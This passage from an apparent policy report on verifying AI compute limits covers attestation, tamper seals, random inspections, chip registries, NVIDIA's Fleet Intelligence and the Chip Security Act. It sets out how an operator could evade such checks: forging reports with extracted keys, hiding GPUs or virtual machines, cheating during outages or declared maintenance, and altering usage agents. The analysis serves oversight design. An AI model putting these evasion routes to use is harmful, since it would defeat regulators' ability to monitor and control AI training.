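A server that uses another machine's TPM fails at the last step, because the hash in its processor's report refers to a different key. Matching measurements would not rule this out, since servers with identical software produce identical values. The certificates identify the machine, and the links between the two reports show that both came from it.

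TEE Anchor is the simplest of the four. An organisation reads the permanent identifier of each processor it owns and signs a certificate containing that identifier. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. Sakurai chose the chip's identifier over its signing key because the key changes with every security update, and the organisation would then have to issue a new certificate. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The tool supports Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no hardware was available.

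These checks are fast enough for a regulator to run on a large cluster. TEE Anchor added 5.2 milliseconds, or about 36%, to the verification of a report from an Intel confidential virtual machine, and 5.5 milliseconds with Intel's older SGX technology. In *Proof of Cloud*, getting a signed report took about 550 milliseconds from a hardware TPM and 300 from a virtual one, and the whole procedure took roughly 600. Checking 10,000 servers one after another would therefore add less than a minute with TEE Anchor and take about 100 minutes with the TPM-based protocol.

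The next table shows what each method would tell a regulator.

| Can the verifier tell... | AMD's provider keys | Intel's ownership endorsements | Data Center Execution Assurance | TEE Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which company runs the machine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| which machine answered? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| what software the host booted? | No | No | Yes, on a dedicated server | No |
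| whether that company has tampered with the hardware? | No | No | No | No |

None of the four covers the GPUs, which do most of the computation in an AI cluster. NVIDIA's GPUs have their own device keys, so someone could extend the idea to them.

### When the certifier is the suspect

The last row of the table matters most to a regulator. Each method moves the tenant's trust from an unknown host to a named company and assumes that the company will behave. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, because the organisation is responsible for guarding those machines. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". It argues that a physical attack would damage a cloud company's reputation and future revenue far more than it could benefit the company.

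This is the same weighing of gains and penalties described earlier for covert adversaries, with values that fit a cloud company. The company gains little from attacking one tenant's server and loses a lot if it is discovered. An operator that wants to train a forbidden model has much more to gain, and it is less likely to be discovered because it tampers with the servers in its own building. It also has a stake in the result of the check. If it signs an endorsement of its own servers, the regulator learns only that the servers belong to the operator, which it already knew.

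The methods are still useful when the party being checked doesn't own the data center. For example, a national regulator may want to check a start-up that rents its GPUs from a large cloud provider. The provider can endorse the servers, and the start-up can't open them or pass off a machine in its own office as one of the provider's. But the provider has to be independent of the start-up, which is doubtful if it has invested in it. Under a treaty, that independence is of little help if both companies answer to a government that wants the forbidden model.

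Flashbots writes that an identifiable data centre owner will remain part of the threat model as long as trusted hardware cannot resist physical attack. The company aims to make visible the trust that users already place in that owner, whereas a regulator needs assurance from someone other than the owner.

### Could an inspectorate sign instead?

It would be technically easy for an inspectorate to sign the endorsements itself. The draft specification for Intel's endorsements, by Bronk and colleagues, separates the issuer, who signs the endorsement, from the owner, whom it names. They had in mind a cloud company or contractor signing on an owner's behalf, but a verifier may decide which issuers to accept. Any organisation can also run the TEE Anchor tool with its own root key. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that a trusted authority could vouch for hardware outside the cloud by combining attestation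 with tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions.

However, while a cloud company signs to confirm that a machine is its own, an inspectorate would have to confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine. Inspectors can do that only if they know what has happened to it.

An operator that has owned a server for a year may already have copied the server's keys or compromised it in other ways, and sealing it now would not undo that. The safest course is for inspectors to take custody of the servers before the operator does. They could collect the servers from the factory or meet the delivery, record the identity of every processor and GPU, install the servers together with the operator's technicians and seal the cases.

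For servers already in use, inspectors would want to replace the keys. Elod, a user of Intel's support forum, asked about the 2025 findings and whether new keys, a physical audit and a locked seal could together establish that a machine was sound. That depends on which secrets an attacker could have copied. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, so an update makes a copied signing key obsolete. But the chip derives them all from secrets fixed at manufacture. If somebody has copied those secrets, no update can help, and the regulator would have to reject the chip.

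Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the underlying secret from AMD's Milan generation of server chips using software alone, without opening a server case. That secret is enough to forge reports on affected chips. A patch now closes the flaw they used, but anyone who copied a secret earlier still has it. Inspectors would therefore need a list of chip generations too old to endorse, as well as a way to keep server cases closed.

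Their second difficulty is repairs. If a cluster has 10,000 servers and technicians have to open 5% of them each year, that is about ten openings a week. At one large site, a resident inspector could attend each repair, check the replacement parts, update the list and apply a new seal. For an operator with 20 small sites, it would be more practical to set failed servers aside until the inspector's next visit, and the regulator would have to allow for the lost capacity.

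Endorsements would also need to expire quickly. Intel's software gives them a five-year lifetime by default, and Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke an individual endorsement early. An inspectorate could issue endorsements that last 90 days and renew them only after a visit. It could also use a separate intermediate certificate for each site, a technique the draft mentions for fleets, to withdraw all of a site's endorsements at once if the operator shut inspectors out.

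The Proof of Cloud Alliance is the closest thing the industry has to an inspectorate. Its members keep a shared register of which chips are at which physical locations. As Sakurai describes it, adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence such as a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this expensive compared with letting each organisation sign for itself, and it is for a company that already trusts its own data centre. Parties to a treaty don't trust each other's data centres, so an entry is worth having to them because someone other than the operator has visited.

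### Seals, cameras and guards

Inspectors cannot watch 10,000 servers all the time, so between visits they would rely on seals and surveillance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites.

A seal shows afterwards that someone has opened a server, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. It works only if the operator can't replace it with an identical one, so each seal needs a feature that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern that inspectors photograph when they apply the seal and compare on their next visit. Checking a seal also reveals little about the operator's work. An inspector needs to see only the outside of the case and a serial number, which are far less sensitive than the firmware versions and launch commands in an attestation report.

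The regulator could seal individual servers, racks or whole halls. Sealing each server gives the most precise information but requires 10,000 seals. Sealing racks would require only 1,250 if each holds eight servers, but repairing one server would break a seal that also protects the other seven, so inspectors would have to account for all eight. Sealing a whole hall is impractical because technicians go in every day.

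Cameras can cover part of that gap by recording who opens which rack. Operators may object that the footage shows their equipment and staff. As a compromise, the commitments described in the previous section would let the recordings stay on site. The inspectorate would receive only salted hashes, and inspectors would view a recording only if a seal is broken. But the cameras are in the operator's building and run on its electricity. If every camera in a hall fails for six hours, it might be an accident, but inspectors would still have to check all the seals in that hall.

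Guards who answer to the inspectorate could respond at once, which seals and cameras can't do. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time guards once holidays and illness are included. This costs little compared with a large AI cluster. But guards are of limited value because technicians have good reasons to carry tools and parts into the hall, and a guard at the door can't see what they do inside a server. Many governments would also resist having foreign guards at a site they consider strategic.

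### Random inspection

Spot checks make the seals much more useful. As described earlier, a regulator that only checks attestation reports has no chance of catching an operator that can forge them perfectly, however many it checks. Seals provide separate evidence, because the operator needs the key to forge a report. If it got the key by opening the server, inspectors can still find the broken seal in a later spot check.

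The list of chip identities also limits what a stolen key can do. Someone who copies one server's key can sign any number of false reports, but every report carries that server's identity because, as Sakurai notes, the chip maker's certificate ties even a stolen key to the chip it came from. A regulator expecting 10,000 identities will accept each of them only once. An operator that wants false passes for 100 servers therefore has to obtain 100 sets of keys, and if it extracts them physically, it leaves 100 opened servers for inspectors to find.

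Suppose inspectors choose 300 of the 10,000 servers at random on each visit and, when they check a server that has been opened, notice the opening half the time. One visit then has a 78% chance of exposing at least one of the 100 opened servers. Four visits in a year raise the chance to 99.8%. Even if the seals reveal only one opening in ten, four visits still give a 70% chance. At five minutes a server, each visit would take 25 hours of inspectors' time.

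As with forged reports, an operator that learned to replace one type of seal perfectly could do so on every server. Inspectors can reduce this risk by using several types of seal and changing the mix between visits, so that the operator can't practice on copies of the seals it will face. They can also open a few servers on each visit and compare the interiors with photographs taken at installation.

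Judgements of how ready such inspections are depend on what the inspections are meant to achieve. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable and cites a study that found no technological obstacle to periodic visits to data centres. He also describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers, whose top level combines short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring. The scheme's designers consider their highest levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. These views are compatible because sending people into a data centre is much easier than being confident that they would detect a state's best attempt at deception.

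### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Another approach is to build hardware that defeats the attack. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure for AI chips that would detect an intrusion and erase the chip's secrets, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari reports their estimate that reaching high standards of physical security could take several years. A false alarm might also destroy an expensive accelerator, whereas a damaged seal requires a visit from an inspector.

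Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. A company avoiding fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which good engineering can address. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could carry out some physical attacks with commercial tools. For both, it is enough to make cheating cost more than complying. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, so Ansari's standard for them is that an attack should leave evidence inspectors can find later. This follows the model of the IAEA, which tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

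This seems the right standard, but the 2025 findings weaken one of the reasons for it. Ansari is reassured about states because editing or probing thousands of chips in a laboratory would be implausibly expensive. But a company could attempt an attack that needs less than $1,000 of equipment and leaves the chip intact as easily as a state could. Tamper-evident features inside the chip would not reveal such an attack, so the seals have to be on the server's case, where the operator would have to break them to reach the hardware.

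Inspectors find evidence of tampering only when they visit, so the time between visits also matters. In the earlier example of a 10,000-GPU data centre, 1% of the GPUs needed about 100 days to reach a proposed treaty's strict threshold. If inspectors come every 90 days and the operator opens its servers just after they leave, only one visit is certain before the forbidden run ends. With the better seals and a similar 1% of servers opened, that visit has a 78% chance of exposing the operator. Monthly visits would allow three inspections in the same period and raise the chance to about 99%. The first would come early enough to stop the run before it was a third complete.

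## Machines and workloads that are never attested

Seals, identity lists and spot checks protect the servers that inspectors know about. If an operator leaves a server off the list, nobody seals it, visits it or sends it a nonce. Attestation can't reveal such a server, because attestation works only when a server responds to a nonce.

A valid attestation response shows that one machine, holding one certified key, booted particular software before signing a particular nonce. If no machine responds on behalf of another, 10,000 valid responses show this for 10,000 machines. The operator therefore has at least that many machines, but it could have more. To confirm that every machine has been attested, a regulator also needs to know the total number of machines.

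Google knows how many servers it has because its staff record each server's hardware when they assemble it. It is also protected if that record is wrong, because a machine that an insider adds without credentials mostly wastes floor space and electricity. By contrast, an AI developer's undeclared server needs no credential from the regulator and can train a model without ever answering an attestation challenge.

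### Where work can hide

An operator could hide an entire site, for example by declaring four data centres and running a fifth in a rented warehouse. Every server at the declared sites could pass every check, and inspectors would still not know where to find the fifth.

The operator could also add undeclared machines to a declared site. With eight GPUs to a server, a hall of 10,000 GPUs holds 1,250 servers, and another 100 GPUs would need only 13 more. Inspectors on site could find them by counting servers and checking serial numbers, but they would also have to open some servers, since one declared with four GPUs could contain eight. A regulator that checks the site only over a network has no comparable way to find them.

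Undeclared work on a declared machine is harder to detect because the machine still passes attestation. As Gloria Z explains, an attestation report proves the launch state of one trusted execution environment. A server can run several virtual machines, and the report from each confidential virtual machine covers only that virtual machine. Suppose an operator gives six of a server's eight GPUs to a virtual machine running an approved inference program and the other two to a virtual machine that trains a model. The report from the first is genuine but contains nothing about the second. If the operator did this on all 1,250 servers, 2,500 GPUs would be training while every report the regulator requested passed verification.

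The regulator could also ask for measurements of the host. These would identify the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, but most hypervisors will start any virtual machine the operator chooses. The regulator would need a hypervisor that starts only approved virtual machines, and would have to review its code.

An operator can also run other software on a server between checks. The server could pass its daily check at noon, reboot into the other software and return to the approved software before the next noon. At Google, such a server couldn't unseal its credential while running the other software. A regulator without that control would have to check often and at times the operator can't predict.

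### How much a small hidden share can do

These gaps would matter less if a small amount of hidden computing power were harmless. In Gloria Z's example of a 10,000-GPU data centre, the hidden 1% is 100 GPUs performing 10^15 operations per second each. They would reach the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The general formula is:

T = C / (f × N × r)

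T is the time needed, C is the threshold, f is the hidden share, N is the number of GPUs in the fleet and r is the number of operations each GPU performs per second. The table gives T for a threshold of 10^24.

| Fleet size | 0.1% hidden | 1% hidden | 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | 3.2 years | 116 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 GPUs | 116 days | 12 days | 2.3 days |
| 1,000,000 GPUs | 12 days | 28 hours | 5.6 hours |

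The time that hidden GPUs of a given type take to reach the threshold depends only on how many there are, f × N, so a regulator can't safely set its tolerance as a fixed percentage of the fleet. To keep the threshold at least a year away, it has to account for all but 31 GPUs. Those 31 are 0.3% of a fleet of 10,000 but only 0.003% of a fleet of a million.

Fleets are also growing quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If one operator's computing power grew at that rate and it kept hiding 1% of it, the time would fall from 116 days to 35 after one year and to 11 after two.

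The table assumes that the hidden GPUs always run at full speed, which training runs don't achieve. At 40% of full speed, 116 days becomes 289. Newer chips would shorten the time because they perform more operations per second.

The choice of threshold makes a much larger difference. Baker and colleagues' framework covers only very large runs. A run that takes 5,000 GPUs three months would take 100 GPUs more than 12 years. A regulator that cares only about runs of that size can tolerate a 1% gap in one data centre, as long as the operator can't combine many such gaps.

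### Counting chips from the factory onward

The operator can't be the only source for the total, so the regulator needs records from somebody else. Chip makers are a natural choice because there are so few of them. If they reported every advanced chip they produced to a registry, and owners reported every later sale, the regulator could do a simple subtraction:

chips missing = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

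Suppose chipmakers have reported a million chips, operators have declared 960,000 and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of 25,000. The remaining 15,000 may include failed chips that nobody reported. But if they all work and are in one place, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 19 hours.

Existing proposals would cover part of this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that the US government require notice of any export, re-export or ownership transfer of a controlled AI chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a central chip registry with technical checks on where the chips are.

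Smuggling to China shows how inaccurate sales records can be. In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained why a chip's designer often doesn't know the final buyer. The chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom could divert it.

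Investigators find some of these chips afterwards. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million as part of much larger contracts. At that average price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips, more than four times the number hidden in Gloria Z's example.

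The total is probably far higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. A regulator relying on legal sales and Chinese production figures would have missed that third. Even 1% of the lowest estimate, or 2,900 GPUs, could perform 10^24 operations in four days if gathered in one place.

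A new registry would therefore start out missing many of the chips already made. This gap would matter less each year as those chips wore out and newer ones overtook them, but only if the registry recorded nearly all new production. That would have to include chips from Chinese makers, whose government would have to agree to report them. As with certifying keys, each state would have reason to doubt figures from companies that answer to its rival.

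### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA makes the chips and attests them through its Fleet Intelligence service, so it is perhaps the company best placed to compare the number of chips sold with the number attested. However, it designed the service to help data centre owners keep their GPUs running.

The operator installs the service's agent on each server with ordinary software installation tools. The agent gathers signed firmware measurements, which don't show what job a GPU is doing, and usage figures such as how busy each GPU is, its temperature, its power draw and any errors.

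All of this goes to NVIDIA's cloud. The operator views it on a dashboard and, according to NVIDIA, can download reports of the fleet's inventory and integrity status. A regulator has no role in this arrangement. It could ask the operator for a downloaded report, but the operator could edit the file first. Getting results directly from NVIDIA would be better.

NVIDIA first presented the service as optional software that customers install themselves and that can't change how a GPU works. Optional software can't establish that every GPU is covered, because the operator decides which servers run it. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could enroll 9,900, and the dashboard would show 9,900 genuine GPUs with correct firmware. The older Hopper chips send usage figures but can't use the attestation feature, and the service doesn't cover other makers' accelerators.

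In late 2026, Fleet Intelligence stopped being voluntary for some customers. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that on 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, says the purpose is to prove where the GPUs are.

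EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from usage data and communication delays. Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors to check sites. It calls the tracking "hardware-level", but NVIDIA describes the agent as software running on the customer's server.

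The requirement brings NVIDIA closer to Google's position. NVIDIA knows roughly how many GPUs a neocloud has bought and can refuse to sell it more if too few of them respond, which gives it some leverage over companies that want to remain customers. But a smuggler or second-hand buyer may have no dealings with NVIDIA, and Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The rule also doesn't cover neoclouds in the United States, where a foreign inspectorate would most want to look.

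Even on enrolled servers, an operator could alter the software agent that reports usage so that a GPU training a forbidden model appears idle. The GPU signs its firmware measurements, but the usage figures come through the agent, which runs on a host that the operator controls. NVIDIA made the agent's source code public so that customers could see what it collects, and this would also make it easier to alter.

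### Finding a chip by timing its reply

The delay check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. If the signal travels at speed v and the reply arrives after time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply over fibre that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request comes from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several trusted servers in different places can narrow down the area. A slow reply is less useful, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The operator can make a chip seem farther from a trusted server by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

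An operator could get around this if it extracted the chip's key and gave it to a computer near the trusted server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses whether methods of locating a chip are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It compares timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and other automatic geolocation methods such as satellite positioning and mapping a chip's network connections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.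 Fleet Intelligence seems to combine an inventory tool with a timing check, so its value as evidence of location probably depends mostly on the timing check.

The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. The team still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results, and Feldgoise says timing has serious limitations.

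Those findings concern export controls, which can succeed without finding every chip. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to prevent all smuggling and describes the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings. For that purpose, a method that finds half the diverted chips would be a great success. A regulator enforcing a limit of 10^24 operations couldn't accept that detection rate, because a few dozen overlooked GPUs could exceed the limit within a year.

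A chip's location also reveals little about its use. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A timing check would give the same result in both cases. Such checks can help detect undeclared sites and missing chips, but they can't reveal undeclared work on a machine that is where it should be.

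### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version covers two export-control classes of high-performance chips and requires exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version requires each covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" when it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so periodic on-site audits or timing would qualify. One mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately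 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists "company attestations" as another option, which seems to mean a company's own declarations, not signed measurements from a chip.

Two provisions of the bill would help a regulator that needs a complete list. Companies would have to report any case in which the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, so a known chip that stopped responding would eventually trigger a report. The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

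The Chip Security Act would not address chips that stay in the United States or what a chip is computing. It also rules out requiring the automatic penalties that make Google's system effective. *The Chip Security Act*, a text by the CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause saying that the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism.

Rehman also objects that the word "periodic" allows inspections at regular intervals, which would let an operator move hidden equipment out before each visit. Rehman's other objection is that the deadlines are long. The first mechanisms would be due one year after the law takes effect, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The government would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so these might arrive only after four years. For comparison, Avellar's *Near-Term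 Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that could be in use in about one year.

In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America's summary of the story, Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

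Tech Policy Press and IAPS may disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. IAPS considers a simpler system, in which software already on the chip answers an occasional timed challenge, and finds it feasible and relatively cheap. NVIDIA's decision to make overseas neoclouds run Fleet Intelligence also makes it harder to argue that the simpler system is infeasible.

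Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a verified licence before they can connect. His plan resembles the chip licensing described earlier and would raise the same political problems.

### Power meters and chip-hours

Undeclared machines still need electricity. If each GPU draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, a secret site with 100,000 GPUs would draw 140 megawatts, which the local electricity company would be very unlikely to miss. But a site with 100 GPUs would draw only 140 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets.

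Metering a declared site also detects large omissions better than small ones. A hall of 10,000 GPUs would draw about 14 megawatts, and 100 undeclared GPUs would raise that by 1%. The total probably varies by more than that as jobs start and stop or the weather changes. Inspectors could install a meter on each rack and compare the sum with the power entering the building, but the operator might attribute the missing 1% to cooling.

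Network meters can also miss a hidden training run. A hidden service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with the outside world all day, but staff can bring in training data on disks and carry out the finished model the same way. To detect that run, inspectors would have to monitor the cables between servers.

The regulator can require the operator to account for chip time on declared machines. Ten thousand GPUs provide 240,000 GPU-hours a day. If the operator's job records cover 228,000 of them, the remaining 12,000 are equivalent to 500 GPUs running all day. That many GPUs could perform 10^24 operations in 23 days.

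An honest operator will also have unexplained hours, since GPUs break down, wait for data and stand idle between jobs. Power meters can help check whether GPUs were really idle, because an idle GPU draws far less power than a busy one. If the operator records 500 GPUs as idle while their racks are drawing full power, it needs to explain the discrepancy.

The meters are less helpful if the operator exaggerates the time its declared jobs need. It could record an inference job as taking 100,000 GPU-hours when the job needed only 90,000, and use the other 10,000 for training. The GPUs would be busy the whole time, so the racks would draw about as much power as the regulator would expect from the records. To catch this, the regulator has to find out how much computing the declared job required, for example by rerunning a sample of it.

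## Interpreting failed and missing attestations from outside

Servers often fail attestation for innocent reasons. Google reports that most failures in its fleet come from bugs in staged rollouts of new software versions. A regulator checking someone else's fleet would see similar failures but know far less about their causes.

### How cloud operators explain a failure

Suppose 400 of Google's servers fail attestation within an hour, all with the same unexpected kernel measurement. Engineers can look up which update those servers were receiving and check whether it would produce that measurement.

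If failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems automatically stop it before anyone has finished diagnosing the problem, so that no more machines fail, and alert the engineers responsible for keeping services running. If reimaging a server (reinstalling its software) doesn't fix the problem, Google returns to the previous version or releases a corrected one.

Repairs can also cause attestation failures. Replacing a network card may replace a root of trust, and the server will fail the check if its policy still lists the old chip. In that case, the repair history explains the unfamiliar chip.

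Azure treats a failure more like a possible break-in and investigates before the host may return. Microsoft says a host may fail because it left the factory with the wrong security settings or because someone tampered with it in the data centre. Investigating first takes longer, but reimaging a server straight away can overwrite files an investigator would want to see, and an operator under inspection that did this would be erasing evidence about itself.

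A regulator looking at the same 400 failures would lack:

- the rollout schedule, which would show whether the servers had just received the same update
- the record of part swaps, which would explain a new chip
- the outage log, which would show whether a power or network fault had hit that part of the building
- the right to log in to a server and read its files.

The operator could hand over the first three, but the regulator would then be relying on the suspect's own records.

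### Bursts and silences

Attestation failures come in bursts because many servers share the same software, switches and power supplies. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, a study covering one year of cloud storage, lists software, hardware, network connectivity and power among the sources of failure. The regulator can also cause a burst, for example by entering a wrong reference value.

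The average number of failures can therefore be misleading. A fleet that averages 100 a day might have 20 on most days and 2,420 on the one day a month when a rollout goes wrong. If the regulator investigates whenever the count passes 130, it will investigate the bad rollout but miss ten tampered servers on a quiet day. An operator that wants to cheat could also wait for a bad rollout, when ten more failures would be hard to notice.

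Even a legitimate update causes attestation failures if the verifier has no record of it. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier comparing hashes with an approved list can't tell such an update from a malicious change. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Keylime, an open-source attestation system, in which unexpected operating system updates made attestation fail. The experiments also found five vulnerabilities that let an attacker avoid detection, so a system that raises many false alarms can still miss real attacks.

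A missing report is harder to interpret than a failed one. A failed report has a signature identifying the machine, and it shows the unexpected measurement. If a known server stops answering, the regulator has neither. The power supply may have died, a technician may have taken the server away, or the regulator's own verifier may be offline. The operator may also have disconnected the server to run something forbidden, and would probably rather do that than let the server sign a report of what it booted.

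When the server starts reporting again, its new report shows what it has booted now, not what it ran during the outage. If a hall of 10,000 GPUs stops reporting for six hours, and each GPU can perform 10^15 operations per second, together they could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of the strict treaty threshold used earlier. The operator could save the model, resume training during the next outage, and reach the threshold after five such outages.

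### One real alarm in a thousand

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how innocent failures can bury real ones. A regulator checks 100,000 machines a day, and 0.1% of them fail innocently, which produces 100 false alarms. There is a 1% chance that the operator has tampered with ten machines. If it has, all ten fail the check. The expected number of real alarms is:

0.01 × 10 = 0.1

On average, 0.1 of every 100.1 alarms is real, or about one in a thousand.

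The total for the day doesn't help much either. If innocent failures are independent of one another, the count will usually be between 80 and 120, so 110 alarms is an ordinary result and raises the probability of tampering only from 1% to 1.7%.

The regulator can do better if it can explain some of the alarms. Suppose the operator's advance notice of maintenance covers 80 of the 100 innocent failures. Or suppose the regulator groups the alarms by cause and finds that 95 come from machines with the same new firmware, which the chip maker confirms it released the day before. The table shows the effect of each.

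| What the regulator knows | Innocent alarms left to explain | Average share of remaining alarms that are real | Probability of tampering if there are ten more alarms than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about causes | 100 | 1 in 1,001 | 1.7% |
| The maintenance schedule | 20 | 1 in 201 | 10% |
| The shared cause of 95 failures | 5 | 1 in 51 | 92% |

The last figure comes from comparing two explanations for 15 unexplained alarms. If the operator has tampered with ten machines, the other five alarms have innocent causes, and five such alarms occur on about 17.5% of days. If the operator hasn't tampered, all 15 have innocent causes, which happens on about 0.016% of days. The result is therefore about 1,100 times more likely if the operator has tampered, so initial odds of tampering of 1 to 99 become about 11 to 1.

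Context therefore helps a regulator a lot, but only if the remaining alarms include those from the ten tampered machines. If the operator tampers with the machines during declared maintenance, their alarms will be among those the regulator has set aside. The example also assumes that tampered machines fail attestation, but an operator that can forge reports would trigger no alarms.

### Tolerating failures or treating them as violations

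If the regulator in this example treated every failure as a violation, it would make 36,500 accusations a year, nearly all of them false. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse under so many false positives. It cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence.

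If the regulator writes off 0.1% of machines as malfunctioning, an operator can use that allowance to cheat. In a fleet of 100,000 servers, the allowance covers 100, which with eight GPUs each could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks. Even an operator that is caught by a check can blame a bug, and a penalty it expects to avoid that way is a weak deterrent.

A hash mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The draft calls this the attribution problem and recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them.

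Part of the problem goes away if the rules make the operator responsible for certain failures whatever their cause. In the draft's system of committed records, an operator that can't produce a record matching its hash fails the challenge outright. If rerunning a job gives a different result, or the two sides' computers produce conflicting results, an investigation follows. The draft doesn't specify what the investigation involves because that is partly a political question.

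### Checking the operator's explanation

Advance notice of maintenance is the simplest remedy. The operator declares which servers it will work on and when, and the regulator expects failures from those servers during those hours. The regulator has to take the operator's word for what the servers run during that time, though it can cap the total hours of maintenance and use power meters to check that the GPUs are idle. Operators can't give advance notice of crashes, and they shouldn't have to wait for a maintenance window to fix a serious security vulnerability.

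For planned updates, the operator could supply the new reference values in advance, or the publisher could sign the hashes of updated files so that a verifier can recognise a legitimate change. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* points out that update packages also contain scripts that may alter the system's configuration, which would still cause attestation failures. It proposes a trusted repository that cleans up the packages so that a verifier can check all the changes. This works for a regulator when the software comes from an outside company, but if the operator wrote the update, the signature shows only that the operator approved its own change.

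Event logs would cover unplanned failures too. The operator could share its rollout records, repair tickets and outage reports, but a log that it writes after a failure may be tailored to excuse it. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the IAEA's approach to this problem in nuclear plants, which is that inspectors should not share their measurements until the operator has made its declaration. Otherwise, the operator could adjust the declaration to exploit measurement errors.

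That order is harder to maintain with attestation because the evidence comes from the operator's own servers. The operator can run the same check and learn which servers will fail before the regulator does. It would therefore have to commit to its rollout plans before each rollout begins and report unplanned events within minutes.

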